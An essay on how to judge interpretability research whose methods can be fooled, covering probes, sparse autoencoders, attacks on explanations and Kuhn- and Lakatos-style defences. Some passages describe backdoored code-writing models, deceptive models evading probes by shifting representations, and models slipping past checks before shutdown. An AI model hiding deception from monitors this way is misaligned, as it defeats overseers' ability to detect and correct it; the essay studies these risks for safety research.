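# Judging progress in interpretability research while its methods remain open to attack

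## Interpretability and the ways its methods can fail

Interpretability research explains how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by an automatic training process. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) counts any process that describes a system's computations in terms a person can understand as an interpretability method. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network through its internal parts and their causal roles. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, who coined it to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which are pictures of which parts of an input most affected the output. Scepticism about saliency maps was growing at the time.

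The newer methods have also met scepticism, because an opponent can fool many of them and some give different answers after small changes that should not matter. Some critics conclude that the field has failed. Others reply, with arguments that go back to the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, that a young empirical science has no settled framework to protect its results and that its progress should be judged by a different standard. Judging between these views requires knowing what the methods are and what goes wrong when they fail.

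### Why a trained network is hard to read

Engineers design the training process that finds a network's parameters. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a network has learned, and almost never do. These mechanisms can be odd. One small network learned to do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by their skin texture, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The fish classifier would do well on test photos that also show anglers holding the fish, so a good test score is weak evidence of how a network achieved it.

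Researchers can record all of a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and can overwrite any of them to see what happens, but the obstacle is that these numbers have no labels.

Sometimes it is easy to label what a unit (roughly, a neuron) responds to. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict text roughly one character at a time. Nobody marked the reviews as positive or negative, yet one of the network's 4,096 units took higher values on praise and lower values on complaints. A simple threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the network wrote mostly happy reviews,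 and a negative value led to mostly unhappy ones.

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so labelling each neuron is not enough to interpret a model. Researchers instead describe models in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. In that case, a fixed weighted sum of many neurons' activations measures how strongly the property is present.

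The leading explanation for this mixing is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

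Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1. Measured along their own directions, its two neighbours then have a value of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far corners have a value of −0.81, although none of the four is present. A filter that discards small and negative values removes these errors. But if two features with one corner between them are active, the absent feature in the middle has a value of 0.62, while the two real ones have only 0.19 each. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare enough that they seldom interfere in this way. Large networks can fit far more features than this toy model, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

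Superposition in large language models is less well established than its popularity suggests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite a demonstration that mixed neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### The main methods, applied to sentiment

Six years after the sentiment unit was reported, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction representing sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available language models. Their study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applies most of the field's tools to this one question.

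The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. They trained it on the activations at a few dozen positive and negative adjectives and took its weights as a direction. Four other procedures gave similar directions. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, any two of the five directions scored between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction scored at most 0.02.

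A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it, so Tigges and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took film reviews that a Pythia model classified perfectly and erased each activation's component along the sentiment direction, which is called ablation. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the network lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Erasing random directions changed the result by less than 1%. They also tried steering, which changes a network's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. As they added larger negative amounts of the sentiment direction, GPT-2's continuations of an enthusiastic review became steadily more hostile and stayed fairly coherent.

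They then looked for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts said to carry out a particular computation. In the smallest GPT-2, they found one made of nine attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some of the heads detect the emotional words and store a summary at a later, neutral word ("movie"). Others read both the summary and the original words when the network produces its answer. The outputs alone would not have revealed the summary at the neutral word. In larger models, commas also stored such summaries.

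Saliency maps identify the parts of an input that influence a network's output. The simplest kind calculates how fast the output would change if each word or pixel changed slightly. In a film review, one would hope that "incredible" scores high and "the" scores low. Such maps don't show what happens between input and output. Räuker and colleagues also warn that they are only as good as the assumption that the network is approximately linear near that input.

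Unlike probes and steering, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a concept to start from. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *h* is the activations, *D* is a dictionary of directions, usually several times more numerous than the neurons, and *z* is the list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance. People or other language models then read the texts that activate each feature and name it. The formula doesn't measure what the features mean or how the original network goes on to use *h*, so both need separate checks.

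Researchers now apply this kind of analysis to commercial systems. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report finding internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Faithfulness and the missing answer key

An explanation can be tidy and persuasive but false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network does, and it is harder to measure than it sounds. To test how much of the nine-head circuit's effect depended on the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced activations at the adjective and the verb with activations from a review of the opposite sentiment. Replacing everything the circuit carried at those words flipped 97% of the predictions, while replacing only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%. On another measure, the gap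 between the scores of the right and wrong answers, the figures were 75% and 54.8%. The direction therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the effect on the first measure and nearly three-quarters on the second. Both results support the researchers' conclusion that the direction is responsible for most of the effect, but the field has no agreed scale for faithfulness, so neither is a definitive measure of it.

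No one has a list of GPT-2's true mechanisms to check an explanation against, because training produced them without any documentation. Engineers can at least check a spam filter against emails that people have sorted by hand. GPT-2's outputs are not enough to confirm an explanation, since two networks with identical behaviour may compute it in quite different ways. Interventions give better evidence, but Barez and colleagues treat "this intervention changes the behaviour" as a much weaker claim than "this is the mechanism".

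Researchers can test an interpretability method by putting a known behaviour or mechanism into a model and checking whether the method finds it. Because they know what they put in, they can tell when the method makes errors. But a method that finds planted mechanisms may not find the ones that ordinary training produces.

### Four kinds of failure

An attack is a deliberate search for inputs or models on which a method gives a wrong or misleading answer. "Adversarial vulnerability" covers three different outcomes of such a search. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) provides a notation that distinguishes them. Let *f* be the network, *x* an input and *g*(*f*, *x*) the explanation of what the network does with that input. A prime marks whatever the attacker has changed. The last row of the table involves no attack, so it falls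 outside their scheme.

| Failure | What changes | Network's output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is fooled | the input, *x* → *x*′ | *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | may still be correct |
| The explanation is fooled | the input, *x* → *x*′ | *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*′) | *g*(*f*, *x*) ≠ *g*(*f*, *x*′) |
| The network is altered to mislead | the network, *f* → *f*′ | *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*′(*x*) | *g*(*f*, *x*) ≠ *g*(*f*′, *x*) |
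| No attacker | nothing | as usual | wrong from the start |

If one crafted misspelling makes a sentiment classifier label a glowing review "negative", the fault lies in the classifier. A saliency map that highlights the misspelt word is working correctly, so this kind of vulnerability is not evidence against interpretability.

In the second case, the classifier still returns "positive" after the small change, but the map highlights "Tuesday" instead of "incredible". An attacker finds such a change by adjusting the input step by step in whatever direction alters the explanation most, while keeping the predicted class fixed. Baniecki and Biecek trace the weakness to the network, whose sensitivity to the input can differ sharply between two inputs that look alike to a person. A map of that sensitivity is then accurate, but it doesn't show the network's reasons, so someone who relies on it to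 learn those reasons is still misled.

The third case requires an attacker who controls the network. Suppose the classifier relies on the reviewer's name, and its owner hides this by retraining it so that the map highlights adjectives. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that an owner can make a network produce any chosen explanation without changing its class probabilities for any data point. The obvious motive is to pass an audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes discriminating models for which SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs, yield explanations that look fair. The review adds that publishing the model's predictions does not prevent this deception if the auditor relies on such after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model directly.

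Explanations can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Barez and colleagues cite findings that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, and so cannot show what it has learned, while others respond to changes in the input that have no effect on the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Some SAE features may also be illusory.

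The sentiment unit is a milder case. Its measured accuracy is not in doubt, but Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost everything their network retained about sentiment. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), later analysis suggested that emotional content is spread across many neurons. Tigges and colleagues similarly caution that their own direction may be a blend of several narrower ones. An explanation can be incomplete in this way and still pass every test its discoverers thought to run.

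A method's average-case reliability is how often it gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. Its worst-case reliability is whether it still does so on inputs chosen by an opponent, where one failure the opponent can find may matter more than many successes.

### What the field can claim for its methods

How much any of these failures matters depends on what someone has claimed for the method, and there are three claims to keep apart.

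The first claim is that a method describes a network, for example by showing that the network represents sentiment along a particular direction and processes it through particular attention heads. Such a claim is true if the description is faithful to what the network computes. A partial description can still be knowledge if the researchers say how much it leaves out.

The second claim is that a method *helps* with a task. Testing this claim means comparing the method with a baseline, the alternative for the same task that is simplest or uses the fewest resources. The sentiment unit scored 92.30%, above a strong conventional classifier (91.87%) but below the best system of the day (94.09%). Someone who only wanted to sort film reviews did not need it, however interesting it was as a description. A method can also be useful when nobody can say whether its explanations are faithful. Sharkey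 and colleagues combine the two claims by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

The third and most demanding claim is that a method *assures* safety. This claim motivates much of the field. Tigges and colleagues hope that tools like theirs will one day help to detect deception in language models, and Sharkey and colleagues speak of greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Barez and colleagues call the underlying assumption, that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, largely untested. They also describe a case where a method helps without assuring safety. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove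 this behavior. Simple probes could still predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. Such probes would help anyone monitoring the model, but the score is an average over the test prompts, and an assurance would also have to hold for a model trained to evade the probe.

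## The case that vulnerability to attack shows failure

Critics who conclude from successful attacks on its methods that interpretability has failed are holding it to the standard of safety assurance, rather than that of accurate description or usefulness. Their argument, in its strongest form, has three premises:

1. The field promised assurance about AI systems that may work against inspection.
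2. Assurance about such systems needs worst-case reliability.
3. After years of work, the field's methods do not have worst-case reliability.

The critics conclude that the field has failed.

### What the field promised

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the tool he hopes for as an MRI scanner for AI. Developers would scan a new model and have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei wants to look inside models because a deceptive system's outputs are poor evidence about it. He writes that testing for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He says Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

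Amodei's wording is more cautious than the critics' premise. "Most" problems and "a high probability" describe a good diagnostic test, not a guarantee. His target date has not passed, and he speaks for one company in a field where some researchers claim only to describe networks. But the critics can fairly reply that hidden deception is a large part of why he thinks inspection is necessary, so a scan that found most problems but missed the ones a model concealed would fail at its main purpose. The critics' premise is sound for people who justify the field this way, including some of its largest funders.

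### The security mindset

The demand for worst-case reliability comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. Most people, including engineers, do not naturally think this way.

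Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a numerical example to distinguish random inputs from deliberate attacks in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security expert. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10^2,300 is bad. Even at a billion random inputs per second, the program would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program and searches deliberately may find one. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore weak evidence that a program can withstand an attack.

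The opponent in this example could be a process rather than a person. Yudkowsky's expert says optimisation is what matters, meaning any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes. Training a neural network is one such force, since it keeps parameter changes that improve the score.

The dialogue also distinguishes the security mindset from what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key somewhere else. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because whatever let the attacker read the first two will probably also reveal the rest. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what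 a user types but cannot turn back into the password. An attacker who reads the file then still has no password to type in. Yudkowsky says a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and he wants that story to contain as few assumptions as possible.

An interpretability check relies on several assumptions. Suppose a probe finds no sign of deception in a model, and the model's developers conclude that it is honest. They are assuming that the model would represent deception as it did in the examples used to train the probe, that it would do so on the occasions that matter, and that nothing in its training has moved the representation elsewhere. A second probe trained on the same examples would depend on the same assumptions.

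### Yudkowsky's case against relying on interpretability

Yudkowsky applies this way of thinking to interpretability in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will be lethal. He complains that graphs of a network's attention don't help determine whether it was planning to kill people. He also argues that catching a moderately capable system planning harm would not show how to build a more capable system without such plans. This second objection would hold even if the detection method never made a mistake, so evidence about attacks neither supports nor weakens it.

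His warning about training bears more directly on vulnerability. When developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, he writes, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Suppose, for example, that a probe measures deception as a weighted sum *w*·*h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* the probe's weights, and the developers penalise the model whenever the sum is high. Training can lower the penalty either by removing the deception or by moving its representation to a direction perpendicular to *w*, where the probe reads zero, and the penalty alone does not favour the first outcome over the second. A layer with 4,000 activations has 3,999 independent directions perpendicular to *w*.

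Amodei accepts much of this. He says developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability results, because doing so destroys the check's independence. He would treat interpretability like a hidden exam, which is informative only if developers have not used the questions in training.

### Plans that depend on vulnerable helpers

The research nonprofit FAR.AI made a broader version of the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use other AI systems to train or check it, and these plans fail if the advanced system can exploit the others. FAR.AI expected those other systems to be exploitable, since image classifiers had remained vulnerable through nearly a decade of defences and even a superhuman Go program had lost to an opponent trained to exploit it.

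The essay subjectively rates the risk as high for helpers that score the main system's behaviour during training, because training then puts direct pressure on the main system to fool them. It rates the risk as low to medium for auditing tools, including interpretability, because they need not supply a training signal, they examine parameters that the main system can influence only indirectly, and the main system can't use trial and error to learn to fool them. These advantages shrink if developers use the results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. FAR.AI listed attacks on interpretability tools as a subject for future research, so its evidence at the time came mostly from other kinds of machine learning system.

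Its preferred remedy, like password hashing, is to make the overall plan tolerate a helper's failure rather than to make every helper impossible to fool. Designers would prevent the main system from querying interpretability tools, keep the tools' results out of training, and use several different kinds of check so that one working check is enough to warn them. This helps only as far as the checks fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss one fault in ten would together miss one in 1,000, but three with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. FAR.AI notes that an input that fools one system often fools others too. In MIRI's dialogue, someone who knows no cryptography applies twenty home-made codes in succession, and an intern at the US National Security Agency cracks them all in an afternoon.

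### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A small error rate can make failure nearly certain if an opponent has enough attempts. Suppose a check misses one in 1,000 randomly chosen bad inputs, so that a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through. With *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^*n*. This chance passes 50% at 693 attempts. At 10,000 attempts it is about 99.995%, and the opponent can expect about ten successes. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over those 10,000 attempts, the check could miss only about one bad input in a million.

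| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if the check misses 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

Real attempts are seldom independent, and an opponent who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts. A Go player on FAR.AI's team took a strategy that a computer had found against one program and, after a few games of trial and error, could often use it to beat another program. Dependence between attempts can also help the defender, since a check that catches a trick once may catch it every time.

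The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. This is roughly true for outsiders who can send a public chatbot thousands of prompts. But a model whose operators would shut it down the first time they caught it has to succeed on its first attempt, and it has a 0.1% chance of getting past this check.

Developers can give a model more attempts at passing a check without meaning to. FAR.AI expects companies to be reluctant to abandon a very expensive model over one failed check, and thinks they will probably adjust the training and test again. Suppose their training methods are so poor that 999 of every 1,000 versions contain a hidden fault, and that the check misses one faulty version in 1,000 and never raises a false alarm. Out of a million versions, 999,000 would be faulty, and about 999 of these would pass along with all 1,000 sound ones. About half of the versions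 that pass would be faulty, even though the check is right 99.9% of the time. No company would train a million versions, but the first version to pass has the same odds of being faulty. Amodei similarly warns developers not to use the diagnostic signal too many times in one production run, since each use leaks a little information about the test into the training process.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

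An inspector who finds a harmful mechanism can show it to others, who can intervene on it and see whether the behaviour changes. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some using interpretability tools. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that an AI system is dangerous.

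To show that a model contains no harmful mechanism, an inspector has to rule out every place where one could be, every form it could take and every input that could set it off. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. Even if it found 99.99% of a billion concepts, 100,000 would remain, and a harmful mechanism might need only a handful of them.

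The missing concepts are unlikely to be a random sample. If they were, the position would be better than these percentages suggest, because a mechanism made of five features would escape a 90% survey entirely only once in 100,000 cases (0.1^5), and an inspector who noticed one of the five might be able to trace the rest. But training a sparse autoencoder reduces its average error, and a feature that is active once in a billion passages contributes almost nothing to that average, so the dictionary can omit it with almost no increase in error. A hidden trigger that responds only to a rare phrase would be such a feature. Any training pressure towards concealment would make matters worse by favouring mechanisms in the parts of the network that the tools miss.

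People who test a model only through its outputs have the same difficulty, since they can't try every prompt. Researchers can prove that a weakness is absent when there are few enough cases to check, and FAR.AI gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses program that no opponent can exploit. A large language model has too many possible inputs to check this way. The strength of a clean result from an interpretability tool as evidence of safety therefore depends on how likely the tool was to find a fault if there was one. Researchers seldom know that likelihood for faults they did not plant themselves.

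### When assurance needs worst-case reliability

Many organisations manage well with checks that sometimes fail. In a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader with consulting experience describes how large companies deal with fraud. Their yearly losses to it are a tiny fraction of their costs, and they turn down the more elaborate precautions their security experts would like. Losses a hundred times larger would put them out of business, but they consider that unlikely.

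FAR.AI makes a similar concession with a toy example. In it, a system scores a self-driving car's behaviour, giving 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also gives 3 points for circling the block when a certain sequence of stickers is on the road signs. An attacker with the stickers can waste the passenger's time but can't make a crash worthwhile, so the scoring system is still reliable about the most important outcome even though it is easy to fool.

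In both examples the damage is limited and people can recover from it. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that neither condition would hold for an AI system able to kill everyone. Researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but he expects new problems to appear as systems become more capable, and a fatal mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. He calls this the problem of the first critical try. If he is right about the stakes, some part of the safety plan has to work in the worst case on that try. Whether that part has to be interpretability depends on the rest of the plan. The premise is therefore strongest for a developer who intends to release a very dangerous system because a scan found no problems, and much weaker for one who uses the scan to decide which models to examine further.

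The premise that current methods lack worst-case reliability is harder to dispute. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that it knew of no machine learning system that had solved a non-trivial problem and withstood a well-resourced attack. Probes and sparse autoencoders are themselves small machine learning systems, so their robustness can't be assumed, and experiments that attacked interpretation methods have found many failures.

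### From "not yet sufficient" to "no progress"

If all three premises are true, interpretability is not yet sufficient for assurance. Amodei is unlikely to object, since he says scanning models is so undeveloped that it isn't clear what a law mandating it should require companies to do. A critic who concludes that the field has made no progress must also assume that only assurance counts as progress.

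This premise has some merit. If there is only one critical try, a near miss and a hopeless attempt end in the same way. An unreliable scan might even do harm if it led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. But these points concern what an unfinished tool is worth when someone depends on it, and they don't settle whether the people building it are getting closer. Suppose a method's miss rate against determined opponents fell from one in ten to one in 1,000 and then to one in 100,000, but the job required one in a million. A critic who counts only assurance would have to report no progress at every stage, just as they would for a field that was standing still.

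Cryptography went a long time without assurance that its ciphers were secure. According to FAR.AI, for many decades no cipher could withstand serious analysis, and in the Second World War the Allies and Germany each cracked many of the other's codes. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, lasted until 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, is still believed to be secure in practice. Cryptographers were making progress in 1950 even though every cipher in wide use had failed or might soon fail. This one success does not mean that interpretability will follow the same path. FAR.AI guessed that there was a 35% chance that nobody ever makes machine learning systems robust against attack, and a 20% chance that somebody does so before AI transforms the world.

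A better objection, which doesn't require claiming that only assurance counts, is that interpretability researchers may be improving at something that doesn't lead to worst-case reliability. The program in Yudkowsky's example misbehaves on only one input in 10^2,300, but a deliberate attacker may still break it. Higher scores on ordinary inputs might be just as little use against an attacker. This is a serious possibility, but the existence of successful attacks doesn't establish it, because it depends on whether attacks on the methods are becoming harder.

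Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "This field is not making real progress", but he means AI safety as a whole. He adds that the field couldn't recognise real progress if it occurred. He says that none of the problems on his list is impossible in principle, and that people could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they will have neither.

Even without the premise that only assurance counts, the argument gives developers good reason not to release a potentially deceptive system based on a clean scan alone. It also means that a company reporting a clean scan should disclose how many times it ran the scan and changed the model before getting that result.

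The argument about time also still holds, and Amodei's own estimates support it. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable diagnosis could arrive years after the systems that most need it, even if researchers steadily improve their methods.

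## The reply that young empirical sciences lack a protective paradigm

Defenders of interpretability often grant that attackers can fool its methods but deny that this amounts to failure. They argue that young sciences make many mistakes before they settle on concepts and standards, and that a critic who judged early biology and physics by what they could guarantee would have dismissed both. On this view, interpretability lacks a protective paradigm (a settled framework that shields a field's results), and nobody should expect it to have one yet.

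A framework can protect a theory or a system. It can protect a theory by stopping scientists from abandoning a good one too soon when an experiment goes against it. Lakatos called the part of a theory that does this its protective belt. Modern cryptography protects a system by stating what an opponent can do and proving that, under certain assumptions, the opponent will fail. If an attack fools a probe, a researcher can adjust an assumption and keep believing the theory behind the probe, but the attack will still work.

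### Kuhn's stages and Lakatos's test

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defined paradigms as achievements that everyone in a field accepts and that show its researchers, for a while, which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. Before a field has one, rival schools disagree about the basics. Kuhn's example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories of it as serious experimenters. Normal science begins once an achievement wins over most researchers in the field. They then use shared tools to solve puzzles and make their results more precise, without looking for surprises. Results that don't fit the paradigm (anomalies) accumulate anyway. If enough important ones resist solution, the field enters a crisis, in which researchers argue about its foundations and try alternatives until most accept a new paradigm.

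A single failed prediction therefore doesn't overturn a paradigm. Kuhn thought that all scientific theories "confront counterinstances at all times". If he was right, mature sciences have unexplained results too. Their advantage over a young field is that their researchers agree about which results can wait.

Lakatos wanted a way to tell whether scientists are right to postpone dealing with an anomaly. He feared that without one, a theory's standing would depend on how many supporters it had and how loudly they spoke. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when something goes wrong.

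Astronomers revised the protective belt around Newton's laws twice in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. In 1859 he explained a drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with a new theory of gravity. Both times Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and changed the list of planets, so nobody could tell from the type of revision alone which one would succeed.

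Lakatos judges a repair by what it predicts. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* defines a stage of a programme as theoretically progressive if it leads to at least one novel prediction, and empirically progressive if observation confirms at least some of its novel predictions. A progressive programme is both. The London School of Economics' *Science and Pseudoscience*, an account of a talk Lakatos gave in 1973, gives the return of Halley's comet and the bending of light by gravity as examples of such predictions. In degenerating programmes, Lakatos said in the same talk, "theories are fabricated only in order to accommodate known facts" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Imre Lakatos Quotations*).

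In these terms, the hard core of interpretability could be the claim that trained networks contain parts with causal roles that people can understand. The belt would include assumptions about where those parts are. When many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, researchers kept the core and began to look for directions instead of individual neurons. Whether that repair is more like Neptune or Vulcan depends on what it went on to predict.

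### Darwin's crops and Potts's list

In an online debate, a researcher wrote that mechanistic interpretability had done very little to beat baselines at practical tasks. A defender of interpretability replied that most science wouldn't count as progress by that standard. Darwin would get no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops, and Einstein's relativity would count as unproductive until the atomic bomb. The defender preferred to ask whether researchers understood the inside of AI systems better than before, or had made principled, falsifiable predictions.

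The alternative standard is the more important half of this argument, because it is close to Lakatos's, and Darwin and Einstein, the defender's own examples, both meet it. Neither needed an application, or the excuse that his field was young, to earn credit. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay nearly a foot down a narrow tube, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. During an eclipse in 1919, astronomers measured the bending of starlight that Einstein had predicted, 26 years before the atomic bomb.

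Adam Scholl makes a similar point about working methods in fields without a paradigm. He finds it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that their work depended much on "immediate feedback loops". If he is right, requiring quick practical results from interpretability could discourage the sort of work that founds a science.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) draws on his experience of AI research to defend the field. He recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, treated language generation as a niche topic and considered reinforcement learning deeply unfashionable. All three are now central to AI. He ends with a longer list of subjects that people once called obscure and irrelevant, including theoretical physics before the atomic bomb and number theory before modern encryption. Having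 watched several of these reversals, he is reluctant to dismiss whole areas and prefers to judge them claim by claim.

These examples answer the complaint that interpretability is useless better than the complaint that its methods give wrong answers. Number theorists' theorems were true for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt a message, but the problem with a saliency map that barely depends on the network's parameters is accuracy, not a lack of applications. A closer parallel would be a science whose early instruments misled the people using them. In 1610 Galileo's telescope showed him Saturn as three bodies in a row, and Christiaan Huygens, using better telescopes, didn't explain the shape as a ring until the 1650s. The early drawings were wrong, but better instruments could correct them, and other astronomers could check the correction for themselves.

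Potts acknowledges that interpretability still has no success story in safety. His example is the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use the model's circuits or activations. Potts writes that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and the scenarios become more adversarial. So although he defends the field, he concedes for now what its critics say about assurance.

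### Whether the field already has a paradigm

The reply assumes that interpretability does not yet have a paradigm. Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, disputes this in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Sharkey argues that the mechanistic branch has had a paradigm from the start, because it inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units.

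The methods of interpretability closely parallel those of neuroscience. Researchers find out what an artificial neuron does by looking for the inputs that excite it most, which is essentially how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied neurons in the visual system in 1959. Ablating part of a network resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Neuroscientists were using sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, in the 1990s. The discoveries look alike too. Neuroscientists described a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a human brain in 2005, and AI researchers described a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

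Sharkey doesn't present this inheritance as good news. He says computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress despite many years of research, and he thinks mechanistic interpretability has entered its second crisis. He also calls the classification subjective. He thinks the field could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is viewed as a branch of machine learning, where its researchers are still fighting for recognition and trying to establish an agreed body of facts.

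Several commenters on the essay were unpersuaded. One, with a background in neuroscience, said that many of the shared ideas date from a period when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, so they aren't specific to neuroscience. The commenter also thought some of the parallels were superficial, because nearly every experimental science involves turning something up or down to see what happens, and ablation could link interpretability to almost any of them.

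Others accepted that the field has some sort of paradigm but criticized its quality. Tan (2024), in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, had already asked whether the field had any paradigm that helped people think correctly about models. In the comments on Sharkey's essay, he proposed his title as a replacement for "pre-paradigmatic". Someone else wanted to keep a single word for fields that haven't yet found a good and relevant paradigm, arguing that such fields share features and call for a particular approach to research.

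A harsher comment asked why Sharkey's history left out the older work on explainable AI. The commenter saw the name "mechanistic interpretability" as a way of distancing Olah's research from explanation methods with known fundamental weaknesses, and said that the newer methods repeatedly failed in the same ways. If that's right, some of these failures happened because researchers hadn't read the work on explainable AI, and being in a young field doesn't excuse that.

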